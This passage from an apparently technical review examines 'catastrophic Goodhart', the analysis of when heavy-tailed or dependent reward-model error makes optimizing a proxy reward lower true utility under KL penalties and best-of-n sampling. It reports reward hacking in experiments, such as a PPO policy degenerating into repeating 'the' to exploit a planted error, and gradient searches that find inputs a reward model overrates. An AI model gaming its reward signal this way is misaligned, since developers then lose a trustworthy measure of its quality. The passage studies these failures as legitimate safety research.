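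A median works better. The median of five errors exceeds 100 only if at least three raters make errors that large, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. The median's tail falls like 1/x⁹, which is still heavy, so the limit in Theorem 5 stays the same. But developers could select much harder before true utility started to fall.

### The word "catastrophic"

A reader who liked the 2023 posts objected to the word "catastrophic" in their name for the failure. The reader argued that an outcome as bad as not optimizing at all "isn't very bad; it's where we started from", and wanted to reserve the word for outcomes much worse than average. The reader also feared that a company such as OpenAI would take the theorems as proof that the worst case is harmless.

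One author gave three replies. First, the name was meant to echo catastrophic forgetting, in which a machine-learning model loses its ability at one task when it learns another. Such a model does no worse at the first task than one that never learned it. Second, the posts did not cover worse outcomes because independence rules them out. Extremal Goodhart can produce such outcomes, and the author called it "overall more important" but said it was not what they were trying to model. Third, the starting point may itself be bad. If alignment training adds nothing, the model is no more aligned than its base model, and for a superintelligent system a random outcome could be a global catastrophe.

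The strength of this last reply depends on the baseline. In the 2023 example, the baseline is a random 10,000-bit document, which would almost certainly be gibberish and do nothing. In the KL version, the baseline is a language model that already works, and a policy with almost no divergence from it is nearly the same model. If developers can run that base model safely, they lose little beyond the cost of training.

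In the KL version, however, independence no longer puts a lower limit on the average of V. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* warns that if V is heavy-tailed, its average could even go to minus infinity. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" therefore suits some cases outside the main theorem better than the theorem itself, but it still became the paper's title.

### Spotting rare outputs

As first published, the 2024 post warned that it could be "impossible" to tell a failing policy from the base policy by observing its behavior, because the two act alike almost all the time. A reader replied that training can't reinforce responses that never occur during training, and that rare responses with rewards high enough to change the policy should be easy to catch as outliers. The reader saw one exception, which they considered much more speculative. A model that has learned to pursue reward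 for its own sake could work out the reward function and produce an extreme response it never tried in training.

One author called the criticism fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but was still concerned about future training methods that optimize better and are harder to inspect. For example, an agent might learn from situations it simulates internally, so that no extreme reward would appear in the developers' records. The author had no particular sense that the field was moving toward such methods.

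Whether developers would notice the problem depends on what they look at. In the earlier example with a 1/t³ tail and t = 1,000,000, reading a thousand responses would probably reveal nothing. But a log of the rewards for a million responses would contain about ten scores above a million, far beyond what the base policy typically produces. Developers who record rewards during training would easily notice these scores. The warning is more relevant after deployment, when developers may no longer score every response. The sentence that drew the criticism does not appear in the paper.

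A simpler correction came from a reader who noticed that the 2024 post seemed to swap its two policies. The first published version had the KL penalty discouraging the base policy from actions that the base policy never takes. The reader also pointed out that the post used "prior policy", "base policy" and "reference policy" for the same thing. The authors fixed the mistake and settled on "base policy".

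### From comments to the paper

The clearest link between the comments and the paper is in the exchange about independence. Thomas wrote there that it would not be surprising if catastrophic Goodhart were impossible whenever V is well behaved and the error is light-tailed at every level of V. The next comment gives the example with a noisy band between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues reuse it in a footnote to support their remark that the obvious ways to weaken independence fail.

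With the corrected limit of 1, that example does not quite refute the conjecture, because selection still leaves V higher than it started. The earlier variant with the noisy band below zero does refute it.

Another commenter recommended Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of limited resources. The 2023 post does not mention this work, but the 2024 post and the paper both cite it, without repeating the commenter's reservation. The commenter objected that every improvement in the model makes something else worse, which excludes free gains, such as moving from the floor to a bed, and deals that benefit both sides. The commenter therefore found it unsurprising that whatever the proxy leaves out gets sacrificed.

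It is less clear whether a comment about occupancy measures influenced the paper. In that comment, under the 2024 post, a reader described the proposal by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan. The reply called the two papers complementary and noted that the latest version of the preprint already mentioned the point. Kwa and colleagues do discuss the proposal in their background section, but they may have added that discussion before the reader commented.

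Kwa also invited others to improve on the 2023 theorems. A comment under *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* links to a prediction market on Kwa's Manifold account about whether someone would strengthen the results or prove something about non-independent error. Corollary 1 later provided a result for non-independent error, but under a different model of optimization.

### Peer review and surviving slips

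Nearly all of the paper's theoretical assumptions were public before its first version appeared in July 2024. The conditions for threshold selection date from May 2023, and the KL results' assumptions of light-tailed utility and deterministic transitions date from May 2024. The condition that the paper added to Theorem 4 also had a precedent in the 2023 appendix.

Kwa and colleagues thank the anonymous NeurIPS reviewers and say they added two experiments "in response to reviewer feedback", one on best-of-n sampling and one on reinforcement learning, both with artificially heavy-tailed error. They attribute no other changes to the reviewers, so the other revisions may have been their own idea. Before these experiments, the paper's only empirical evidence was that existing reward models seem to be light-tailed, and it had no example of the failure described in its title.

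Several slips remained after review. The conclusion refers to policies with very high proxy reward "even with zero KL divergence", but a policy with zero divergence is the base policy, so it earns the same reward. The theorem allows the divergence to be arbitrarily small but not zero. A caption in the appendix gives the limit of an average as 1 instead of 1.5, although scores above t average 1.5t in that example. The main text cites the wrong table for the search settings.

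The required NeurIPS checklist at the end of the paper still contains the instructions that authors are told to delete. It refers to a nonexistent Section 7 and places the proof of Theorem 5 in separate supplemental material, although the proof is in the appendix. Those mistakes are harmless, but Kwa and colleagues also answer "Yes" when asked whether every theoretical result has its full assumptions and a correct proof, although Theorem 4 is stated without its full assumptions and lacks a correct proof.

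## Tests on real and artificial rewards

In 2024 Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models for heavy tails and found no clear sign of them. They also ran two experiments with heavy-tailed error built in, and in both the proxy reward diverged from quality.

### Three samples of scores

The smaller reward model is an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia, with 1.4 billion parameters. The larger one is Starling 7B-alpha, with about 7 billion. Both had done reasonably well on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. Each scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens chosen uniformly at random. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens that the chat model Llama 7B-chat had continued from five random tokens. (One sentence in the methods names Llama as the second scorer of the random sequences, but the caption and the results name Starling.)

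The Llama sample matters most because the theorems are about the base policy's own outputs, and no developer starts from a policy that picks tokens at random.

### Reading the plots

A normal probability plot shows the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal distribution. Normal data give a straight line, and an upward bend at the right-hand end means the highest scores are more extreme than a normal distribution would produce. The tail may still not be heavy, because an exponential tail also bends upwards on this plot. An exponential probability plot is closer to the definition of a heavy tail, since a heavy tail keeps getting steeper on it, while a tail lighter than exponential bends down.

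The Hill estimator looks for power laws. With the scores sorted from the highest down as s₁, s₂ and so on, the estimate from the top k scores is

H = (1/k) · Σ log( sᵢ / sₖ₊₁ ), summing over i from 1 to k.

If the tail falls like 1/x^a, H settles near 1/a over a range of k. If the tail is light, H drifts towards zero as k shrinks and the threshold rises. Because H is positive for any data, a positive value is little evidence of a heavy tail unless H also stays roughly constant as k changes.

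| Distribution | H from top 5% | H from top 1% | H from top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Power law 1/x⁵ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Lognormal | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

The lognormal row shows that the Hill estimator can miss some heavy tails. The theorems apply to lognormal error, but the Hill estimate for a lognormal distribution never settles at a positive value. An estimate that fails to stabilize is therefore evidence only against a power law, and the error may still be heavy-tailed.

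The estimate also depends on the scores' zero point. Adding 5 to every score in the normal example lowers the top-1% figure from 0.13 to 0.04. Training on comparisons uses only the difference between two scores, so a reward model's zero point is arbitrary.

### What the samples showed

The Pythia model's scores on random text were close to normally distributed. Starling's scores on Llama's text were also roughly normal, with a longer left tail than right tail. The Hill estimate did not stabilize, and the exponential plot bent down. The exponential plot is the best evidence of the three because it also counts against a lognormal tail, at least over the range that 16,000 samples cover.

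The results for Starling on random text were ambiguous. The scores were skewed slightly to the right and had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and the exponential plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 at the higher values and fluctuated at the lower ones. Kwa and colleagues call this consistent with a light tail, and a normal distribution does give 0.21 at the top 5%, but a heavy-tailed 1/x⁵ power law gives exactly 0.20. They reasonably put more weight on the Llama sample.

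### Searching for high-reward inputs

Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so Kwa and colleagues also searched for inputs that Starling scores highly. They used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a faster version of a method for finding text that gets around a chatbot's safety training. Broadly, the search uses the reward model's gradients to estimate which token replacements would raise the score, tries some of them, and repeats. Each run had 1,000 iterations on inputs of 133 tokens.

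The question is whether a policy could exploit the best input found. Suppose a policy behaves like Llama 99% of the time and produces this input the other 1%. If Llama's own probability of producing it is q, and α is 0.01, the KL divergence is about

α · log(α/q) = α · (log α − log q).

The logarithm of q is −1339.70, so the divergence is 0.01 · (−4.61 + 1339.70), or 13.35 nats. The average reward rises by only about 0.026.

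The paper has two sign errors here. It gives the KL divergence as α(log α − 1339.70), which would be −13.44 nats, but KL divergence is never negative. It gives the gain as α · (2.2377 − 0.3329), which is 0.019. The stated gain of 0.0257 requires a plus sign, so the base policy's average reward was presumably −0.3329. The stated results are right once both signs are corrected.

The discovered input raises the average score very little for the KL divergence it requires. Threshold selection with a KL divergence of 13.35 nats would keep the best one in about 630,000 of Llama's responses. If Starling's scores are normally distributed, that would raise the average by nearly five standard deviations. To raise the average by one point with a KL divergence of a tenth of a nat, the discovered input would have to score about 13,000 points above average, but it scored 2.57 above.

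But the search selected for high reward regardless of probability. The input's negative log-probability under Llama is about 10.1 nats per token, close to the 10.4 for a token picked uniformly from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000, so the input is roughly as improbable as random text. A readable string with the same score and a log-probability of −200 would require a KL divergence of about 2 nats instead of 13. The search shows that this kind of input is useless to a KL-penalized policy, but not whether more probable inputs with very high scores exist.

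### What the measurements leave out

All of these figures describe the proxy reward U, which is the right quantity for Corollary 1 because the corollary assumes that U is heavy-tailed. If U is light-tailed, no policy can reach enormous proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, whatever the distribution of the error.

Theorem 4, the success theorem, instead assumes that both the error X and the true utility V are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed U as a strong indication of light-tailed error. They note that X and V could both be heavy-tailed while U is not, but consider this unusual. It seems less far-fetched when terrible responses get ordinary scores, because the error X = U − V is then large. Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to fluent medical advice whose true utility is −10,000. The error is 10,001, but it doesn't show up in the distribution of scores. Such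 errors do not attract the optimizer to a response, as an inflated score would, but they mean that a plot of U can't establish the conditions of Theorem 4.

The sample size also limits what the test can show. If one response in a million came from a separate, very heavy-tailed source, a sample of 16,000 would miss all of them about 98% of the time. The search covers some of this gap, but it can't try most of the roughly 10⁵⁹⁹ possible strings of 133 tokens. Bounded scores can be heavy-tailed only approximately, so the useful question is whether the tail stays heavy far enough out for a policy to exploit it.

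### Later measurements

Other researchers have since plotted many reward distributions, usually to predict how well best-of-n sampling will work. Most of their plots cover responses to a single prompt, and a KL penalty also compares models one prompt at a time. None of the measurements below shows a heavy upper tail, in the sense used here, among a base model's ordinary responses.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) found that the scores from each of three reward models formed two overlapping normal clusters, and so had a light tail. Its plotted examples use 1,024 responses to each of nine mathematics questions.

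When the score distributions are skewed, the long tail is usually on the left. *AdaBoN* (2025) reports left-skewed scores for the vast majority of prompts with one pair of language and reward models. *BEACON* (2025) found roughly normal scores from a Nemotron reward model, with a few low outliers on some questions. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the scores for all four example prompts, with 8,192 responses each, have skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. Those scores come from the "gold" reward model that stands in for true utility, so they are evidence about V rather than U.

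Li, Qian and Mou (2026) examined the upper tail most directly, in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. They had a small Llama model complete partial answers to competition mathematics problems, 5,000 times each in the two main examples, and scored the results with Skywork-Reward-V2. The bulk of the scores was often irregular, but the top 20% closely followed the upper part of a normal curve, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.999 in the main examples. Nine further cases looked similar. Li and colleagues describe the tail as strictly well-behaved, which is too strong, because nearly all of the 1,000 scores in the top fifth are only moderately high and just five lie in the top 0.1% of the full sample.

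*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) does report heavy tails, but it uses the term differently from the theorems. Hsu, Lei and Chen applied a version of the Hill estimator to 1,024 responses for each of 500 prompts and found that the estimates varied widely between prompts. They first scale rewards to between 0 and 1, and their estimator measures how densely scores cluster near 1. In their model, the probability that a score falls within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ), and a large κ counts as a heavy tail. When κ = 1, scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them lie within 0.1 of the maximum, compared with one in ten billion when κ = 0.1. All of these distributions are bounded, so they are light-tailed in the theorems' sense.

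### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Mathematics problems allow the error itself to be studied. If true utility is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the error never differs from the score by more than 1, so the two have the same kind of tail. No response can be so bad that it has a very large error despite an ordinary score.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) used 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but with most of the reward models, the scores of wrong responses often had larger variance. Wrong responses may therefore make up most of the highest-scoring responses even if all the score distributions are normal.

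A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose half the responses are correct, with a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and half are wrong, with a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. At a threshold of 3, correct and wrong responses are equally likely to pass. At a threshold of 6, wrong responses are about 110 times as likely to pass. The error here is light-tailed but depends on quality, a case that Theorems 4 and 6 exclude.

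### How tail estimates go wrong

In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) tested the statistics behind claims about tails on toxicity scores for text from four language models. Zhou fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold. Its shape parameter, the tail index, is positive for a power law, zero for an exponential tail and negative for a tail with a hard upper limit. Unlike the Hill estimate, this estimate does not change if every score shifts by the same amount.

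Zhou's procedure caught three false alarms:

- With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009.
- The toxicity scores were probabilities between 0 and 1, and they gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which look extremely heavy-tailed. After a transformation that removes the upper limit, the indices at the highest threshold were between −0.18 and 0.
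- Two models seemed to differ at one choice of threshold, but not at the neighbouring ones.

Zhou notes that the 2024 reward measurements avoid the second trap because the raw reward had no upper limit, and considers their conclusion consistent with the corrected toxicity results. Zhou describes that conclusion as one about reward-model errors, but the measurements were of scores. Zhou also points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a distribution of this kind or check its stability across thresholds.

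Such a fit could probably have settled the ambiguous case. With 300 scores in the top 1% of 30,000, the index would have a standard error of about 0.06, small enough to distinguish 0.2 from zero. An index of zero would not have ruled out every heavy tail, because the lognormal distribution is heavy-tailed and also has an index of zero.

### Best-of-n with built-in error

Reviewers prompted the paper's first artificial experiment, in which Kwa and colleagues drew V and X independently from known distributions and kept the sample with the highest sum. They gave V a standard deviation of 2 and X one of 1, so that most of the variation in ordinary scores came from quality. The number of samples n ran from 1 to 65,536, with 100 trials. V followed either a normal distribution or a Student t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, whose tail falls like 1/x¹⁰.

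| Error X | What happened to true utility |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rose throughout |
| Lognormal | Peaked at around 100 or 1,000 samples, then declined |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | Peaked at around 100 or 1,000 samples, then declined |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom, with normal V | Peaked at around 100 or 1,000 samples, then declined |
| Student t, 5 degrees of freedom, with Student t V | Reported peak near 100,000 samples |
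| Lévy | Never rose significantly above zero |

The Lévy distribution is an extreme case. Its tail falls like 1/√x, so it has no finite mean or variance, and a huge error outweighs any difference in quality almost immediately.

The reported peak near 100,000 can't be right as stated, because both the peak and the decline that the caption describes after it lie beyond the largest n tested. A calculation from the two distributions suggests that the peak is probably at roughly 45,000 samples, where average true utility is about 9. Between 25,000 and 65,536 samples, the average changes by only about 0.1, while each plotted average, taken over 100 trials, has a standard error of about 0.6. The experiment therefore could not locate the peak precisely or detect the decline after it.

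All but one of the pairings satisfy the assumptions of Theorem 5 or Theorem 6 by construction, so their results agree with those theorems, as expected. The exception is lognormal error with a Student t-distributed V. A lognormal tail eventually falls faster than any power law, so Theorem 5 applies only with error and utility swapped, and true utility must rise again far beyond the largest n in the experiment. The experiment adds a sense of scale by showing that, with several kinds of heavy-tailed error, true utility started to fall after only a few hundred samples, a number developers can easily reach.

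### PPO with a reward for "the"

In the second artificial experiment, Kwa and colleagues used PPO to train a Pythia language model with 1 billion parameters. They treated the score from a reward model based on the same Pythia model as the true utility, and added a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Responses could be up to 256 tokens long, the software adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5, and they did not clip the rewards.

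Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more often than usual. Later its responses were mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed 10⁹. To get that high with at most 256 tokens, the error must grow very steeply with the number of times "the" appears, though the fourth power of that number would be enough.

The experiment had a stand-in for true utility, but the paper gives no figures for it. Its only evidence that quality fell is two sample responses, one from early in training and one from late. The late one is worthless as text, but catastrophic Goodhart is a claim about averages, and two samples can't show whether average true utility rose, fell or stayed the same over training.

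The paper doesn't report the divergence that training reached either. If the target of 0.5 nats follows the paper's definition, it is an average per token, so a full-length response could reach 128 nats. That is far from the vanishing divergence of Theorem 1, so the run is closer to the case in which developers adjust β to meet a target.

An experiment with a planted error can show that a standard algorithm will find and exploit such an error despite a KL penalty, but not that real reward models contain one. This error was also unusually easy to find because each extra "the" raised the reward, so training could approach the extreme in small steps. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the settings, that clipping the reward would have prevented it, and that failure is not inevitable in RLHF with heavy-tailed error.

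### Tracking a second reward

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2026 and did report a measure of quality. They too describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so they made the tails heavy themselves. They raised the size of each reward r to a power, |r|^κ, and kept its sign, using κ = 1, 6, 8 and 10. If the original scores have tails like a normal distribution's, any κ above 2 makes them heavy-tailed. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these rewards for up to 1,500 steps and judged the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training.

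With a KL penalty and κ above 1, the training reward generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the base policy, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score usually rose and then levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the reward, instead of taking powers, gave the same pattern.

The power transformation does not change the ranking of responses, so best-of-n would pick the same responses at every κ. The collapse must therefore come from the effect of reward size on training, not from new ranking errors.

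The comparison between penalties is harder to interpret. All the runs used the same penalty weight, β = 1, but Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher-order penalties were at least as strong for any given policy. Some of their advantage may come simply from being stronger.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for heavy tails that no one had deliberately introduced. They trained a small Qwen model to attack a Skywork reward model with token strings that didn't have to be readable. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards grew heavier than a normal distribution's, and a separate reward model's score for the decoded text first rose and then declined. Rényi penalties reduced both effects.

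This is the closest any of these experiments comes to finding a heavy-tailed reward in a real reward model, but the rewards were compared with a normal distribution, and a tail can be heavier than normal and still be light. The rewards also came from a policy that was attacking the reward model, whereas Theorem 1 concerns the base policy's scores, which may have been light-tailed.

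## Does heavy-tailed error explain measured overoptimization?

Kwa and colleagues do not attribute the overoptimization that other researchers had already measured in reward models to heavy-tailed error. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, and under Theorem 4, light-tailed, independent error should not stop true utility from growing, so they treat the earlier measurements as a puzzle. The most likely explanation is that the error is not independent, and the shape of the measured curves supports this.

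### The measured curves

The measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for true utility. With this "gold" model they labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by PPO, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

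One of their prompts is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 samples was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, and the gold score was back up to 0.55. Results for single questions are erratic like this, but averaging over many questions gives smooth curves in which the gold score rises and then falls.

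With d = √KL, the fitted formulas for the gain in average gold score are

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d).

The coefficients α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples (about 6 nats). The formula then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000 samples (about 10 nats).

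The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. Larger proxies have a smaller β, so their gold scores peak later and higher.

### The lemma and the early reply

An appendix to the same paper contains the lemma that Thomas and Kwa later generalized. Let V be normal and independent of X, and let X be either normal or confined to within δ of its mean. Then

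E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)) + ε,

where ε is zero for normal error and becomes negligible relative to Var(X) as δ shrinks. The expected gold score is then a rising straight line in the proxy score. Gao and colleagues concluded that this kind of error alone cannot make the gold score fall, so either the noise has some other distribution or another form of Goodhart's law is at work.

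They favoured the second option. In their reading, regressional Goodhart accounts for the gap between the slope of the proxy score and α, and extremal Goodhart accounts for most of β. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This is an interpretation of the fitted curves, and none of the experiments separates the two mechanisms.

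Thomas and Kwa pursued the first option. The early reply to Kwa's announcement, apparently written by Gao, favoured extremal Goodhart or some other dependent error. The writer said that the team had also noticed the heavy-tail effect but had only worked out a case in which it does not occur, and that heavy tails seemed "unlikely to be the main reason for overoptimization". The writer offered this as an intuition, but it matches the paper's earlier argument.

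### The mismatch

Kwa and colleagues reached a similar view in 2024. They attribute the discrepancy to dependence between error and utility, and suggest that a policy optimized for high error may activate features of the reward model that are undesirable under the true utility. High-error responses would then be worse than average, whereas under independence they are no better than average. They call for research into why this happens and ask whether developers could build reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences.

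A footnote gives two alternatives. Better search methods might still find heavy-tailed rewards in open reward models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed error while open ones do not. In the second case, Theorem 1 would explain the measurements "straightforwardly".

Gao and colleagues' proxy scores are evidence against the second alternative. Zhang and colleagues show that if a score has a tail like e^(−x^θ), the best of n samples grows like (log n)^(1/θ). For a normal tail, θ is 2 and the proxy score plotted against d is roughly a straight line. For an exponential tail it grows like d², and for a heavy tail it grows faster still. Gao and colleagues found that their best-of-n proxy scores bend slightly downwards when plotted against d. So the proxies behaved like light-tailed ones over the range in which the gold score rose and fell.

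Theorem 1 is also the wrong theorem to explain the measured overoptimization. It concerns policies with almost no divergence and does not involve true utility, whereas the gold score fell as the divergence grew. The gold score also fell under best-of-n sampling, which does not search for low-divergence policies. Theorem 5, on threshold selection, would be the closer match.

The first alternative is harder to rule out, but it would not explain why ordinary sampling leads to overoptimization. If only a stronger search can find the responses in a reward model's heavy tail, ordinary sampling does not reach them.

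Neither paper discusses a third possibility, that independent, light-tailed error causes the decline. Theorems 4 and 6 describe what happens in the limit, and true utility can fall a long way before then. Suppose V is standard normal, and the error is normal with standard deviation 1 for 99% of responses and 10 for the rest, regardless of their quality. This error is light-tailed. Under threshold selection, average true utility peaks at 1.45 at a divergence of about 3.7 nats and drops to 0.13 by 6 nats. It eventually rises without bound, but doesn't regain its earlier peak until the divergence exceeds 110 nats, which no feasible amount of sampling could reach.

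An error like this would show up in a plot of scores, because a sample of 16,000 would include about 160 responses from the wide group. Plots of Starling's scores look roughly normal, so such an error is implausible for that model. This evidence comes from how the scores are distributed over the range sampled, and it depends little on whether the tail is strictly light or heavy.

The comparison also mixes different reward models. Gao and colleagues optimized against OpenAI's proxies but did not report tail estimates for them. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two open models without testing whether optimizing against those models lowers true utility.

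### What the shape of the curves shows

Three features of the curves help to tell the explanations apart.

| Feature | Independent normal error | Independent heavy-tailed error | Dependent light-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score roughly linear in √KL | yes | no | yes, if the proxy score is close to normal |
| Gold score falls after a peak | no | yes | possible |
| Gold score falls below its starting value | no | no | possible |

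Light tails do explain the early rise. Gao and colleagues scaled the gold score to a variance of 1, so if it is roughly normal, the bound σ√(2 · KL) limits the gain to √2 · d. If proxy and gold scores are jointly normal with correlation r, the policy with the highest proxy score at each divergence gains r · √2 · d in gold score, so α depends on how accurate the proxy is. The bound also implies that the reinforcement learning formula must fail near zero, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues note.

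*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* extends this account to the amount of training data. It models gold rewards as independent normal draws and proves that no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the divergence exceeds the logarithm, the data no longer contain enough information to say which responses are better, and moving further gains nothing.

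In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000, and the peak gold score grew roughly like √(log M). With the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, so the results do not distinguish between the two, though they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M.

In this model, gold reward levels off but does not decline. The proof uses a proxy that scores each response at its expected gold reward given the data, so the average proxy score equals the average gold score however hard anyone optimizes the proxy. Real proxies are not calibrated in this way. They overrate the responses that optimization favours, and the margin grows as optimization increases.

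Dependence between error and utility does not by itself make the gold score rise and then fall, either. If the two are jointly normal, the gold score changes in proportion to d, so it only rises or only falls. To get a rise followed by a fall, the relationship between error and utility has to change between ordinary and extreme scores. That change is extremal Goodhart, so the explanations in the 2024 paper and the early reply are nearly the same on this point.

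The earlier made-up example of correct and wrong answers behaves this way. Half the answers are correct, and scores in each group are normally distributed, but the wrong answers have a lower average and more variation. The share of correct answers among those selected rises from 50% to 66% at a divergence of about 1 nat, then falls back to 50% by 3.8 nats and to below 1% by 11 nats.

Independent heavy-tailed error gives a different curve from those Gao and colleagues fitted. In the earlier example with 1/x³ error, average true utility at 2.4 nats is close to its peak. By 6.8 nats it has lost about three quarters of that gain, and it then flattens out towards its starting value without going below it. With this kind of error, no method that reweights responses by an increasing function of the proxy score, including best-of-n, can push average true utility below its starting value. But a best-of-n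 curve of the kind Gao and colleagues fitted, with a peak at 2.4 nats, would drop past its starting value at 9.6 nats and keep falling.

A gold score clearly below the base policy's would therefore be evidence of dependence, however heavy the tails are. The fitted formula is weaker evidence than a measurement, because it can't hold for arbitrarily large d. If low gold scores are as rare as in a normal distribution, the bound that limits gains also limits losses to √2 · d, so a loss that grows like d² must eventually slow down.

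No published work appears to have derived α or β from a tail exponent. Zhang and colleagues' θ sets the power at which the proxy reward can grow, but it doesn't determine the gold score's coefficients. Dependence has not produced a prediction of β either, and it can fit almost any curve, so it is a less satisfying explanation than its success so far might suggest. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of best-of-n and similar methods that found four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Which one occurs depends on how the error relates to the behaviour that optimization favours.

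### Hacking bounded rewards

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the tail criterion to AI safety in general. It cites the theorems of El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka for the claim that the outcome "depends critically" on the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal. But if rewards have an upper and a lower limit, training can still go wrong even though the error cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense.

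*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with only three possible outputs. The base policy produces the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their true utilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks the two common outputs correctly but puts the rare, worst output narrowly in first place. Exponential tilting gives the following averages.

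| β | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.036 | 0.6 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 2.3 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| Limit as β → 0 | 3.9 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

This is a complete overoptimization curve under a KL penalty, and no error in it is larger than 0.28. The damage comes from where the error falls. Shang and colleagues also classify harmful errors by which outputs receive too much reward. They add that a bad output with only a mediocre proxy reward can also do harm, because training may stall near it before reaching a better one.

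In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees, where rewards are bounded and a computer can find the optimal policy almost exactly. They paired true rewards with proxies at varying distances and gradually increased the optimization pressure. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. One of their two ways of setting the pressure adds a bonus for randomness, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards a policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

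Their explanation is geometric and doesn't involve the tails of the error. The frequencies with which a policy can visit each situation and take each action form a many-sided solid, and the proxy and true rewards each increase in a fixed direction across it. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, increasing the proxy reward also increases the true reward at first. When the policy's path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the surface, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Stronger optimization makes the path reach more faces.

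The evidence from language models is less clear. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' answers to human-written ones. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the formula can fit a measure of quality that has a lower limit. But the study does not show whether the reward implicit in this kind of training has a heavy or light tail.

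Hsu and colleagues scaled proxy rewards to between 0 and 1 and used rules to check answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Accuracy typically rose and then fell as they increased the number of samples in best-of-n to 1,024. The bounded scale adds little to the evidence against heavy-tailed error as the cause, because best-of-n would have chosen the same answers from the unscaled scores, however heavy their tails. Bounded rewards are the strongest evidence where the optimizer responds to the size of the reward, as in the three-output example and the simulated environments.

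A bounded score can also mislead when nobody changes the model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a 2026 case in which an altered prompt raised a measure of "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the expected vocabulary. The model became no more precise at identifying defects, its actual task.

### Training without a KL penalty

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of regularization, used in most implementations as of 2026. But the best-known overoptimization curves do not show the penalty failing, because Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all but one of their reinforcement learning experiments.

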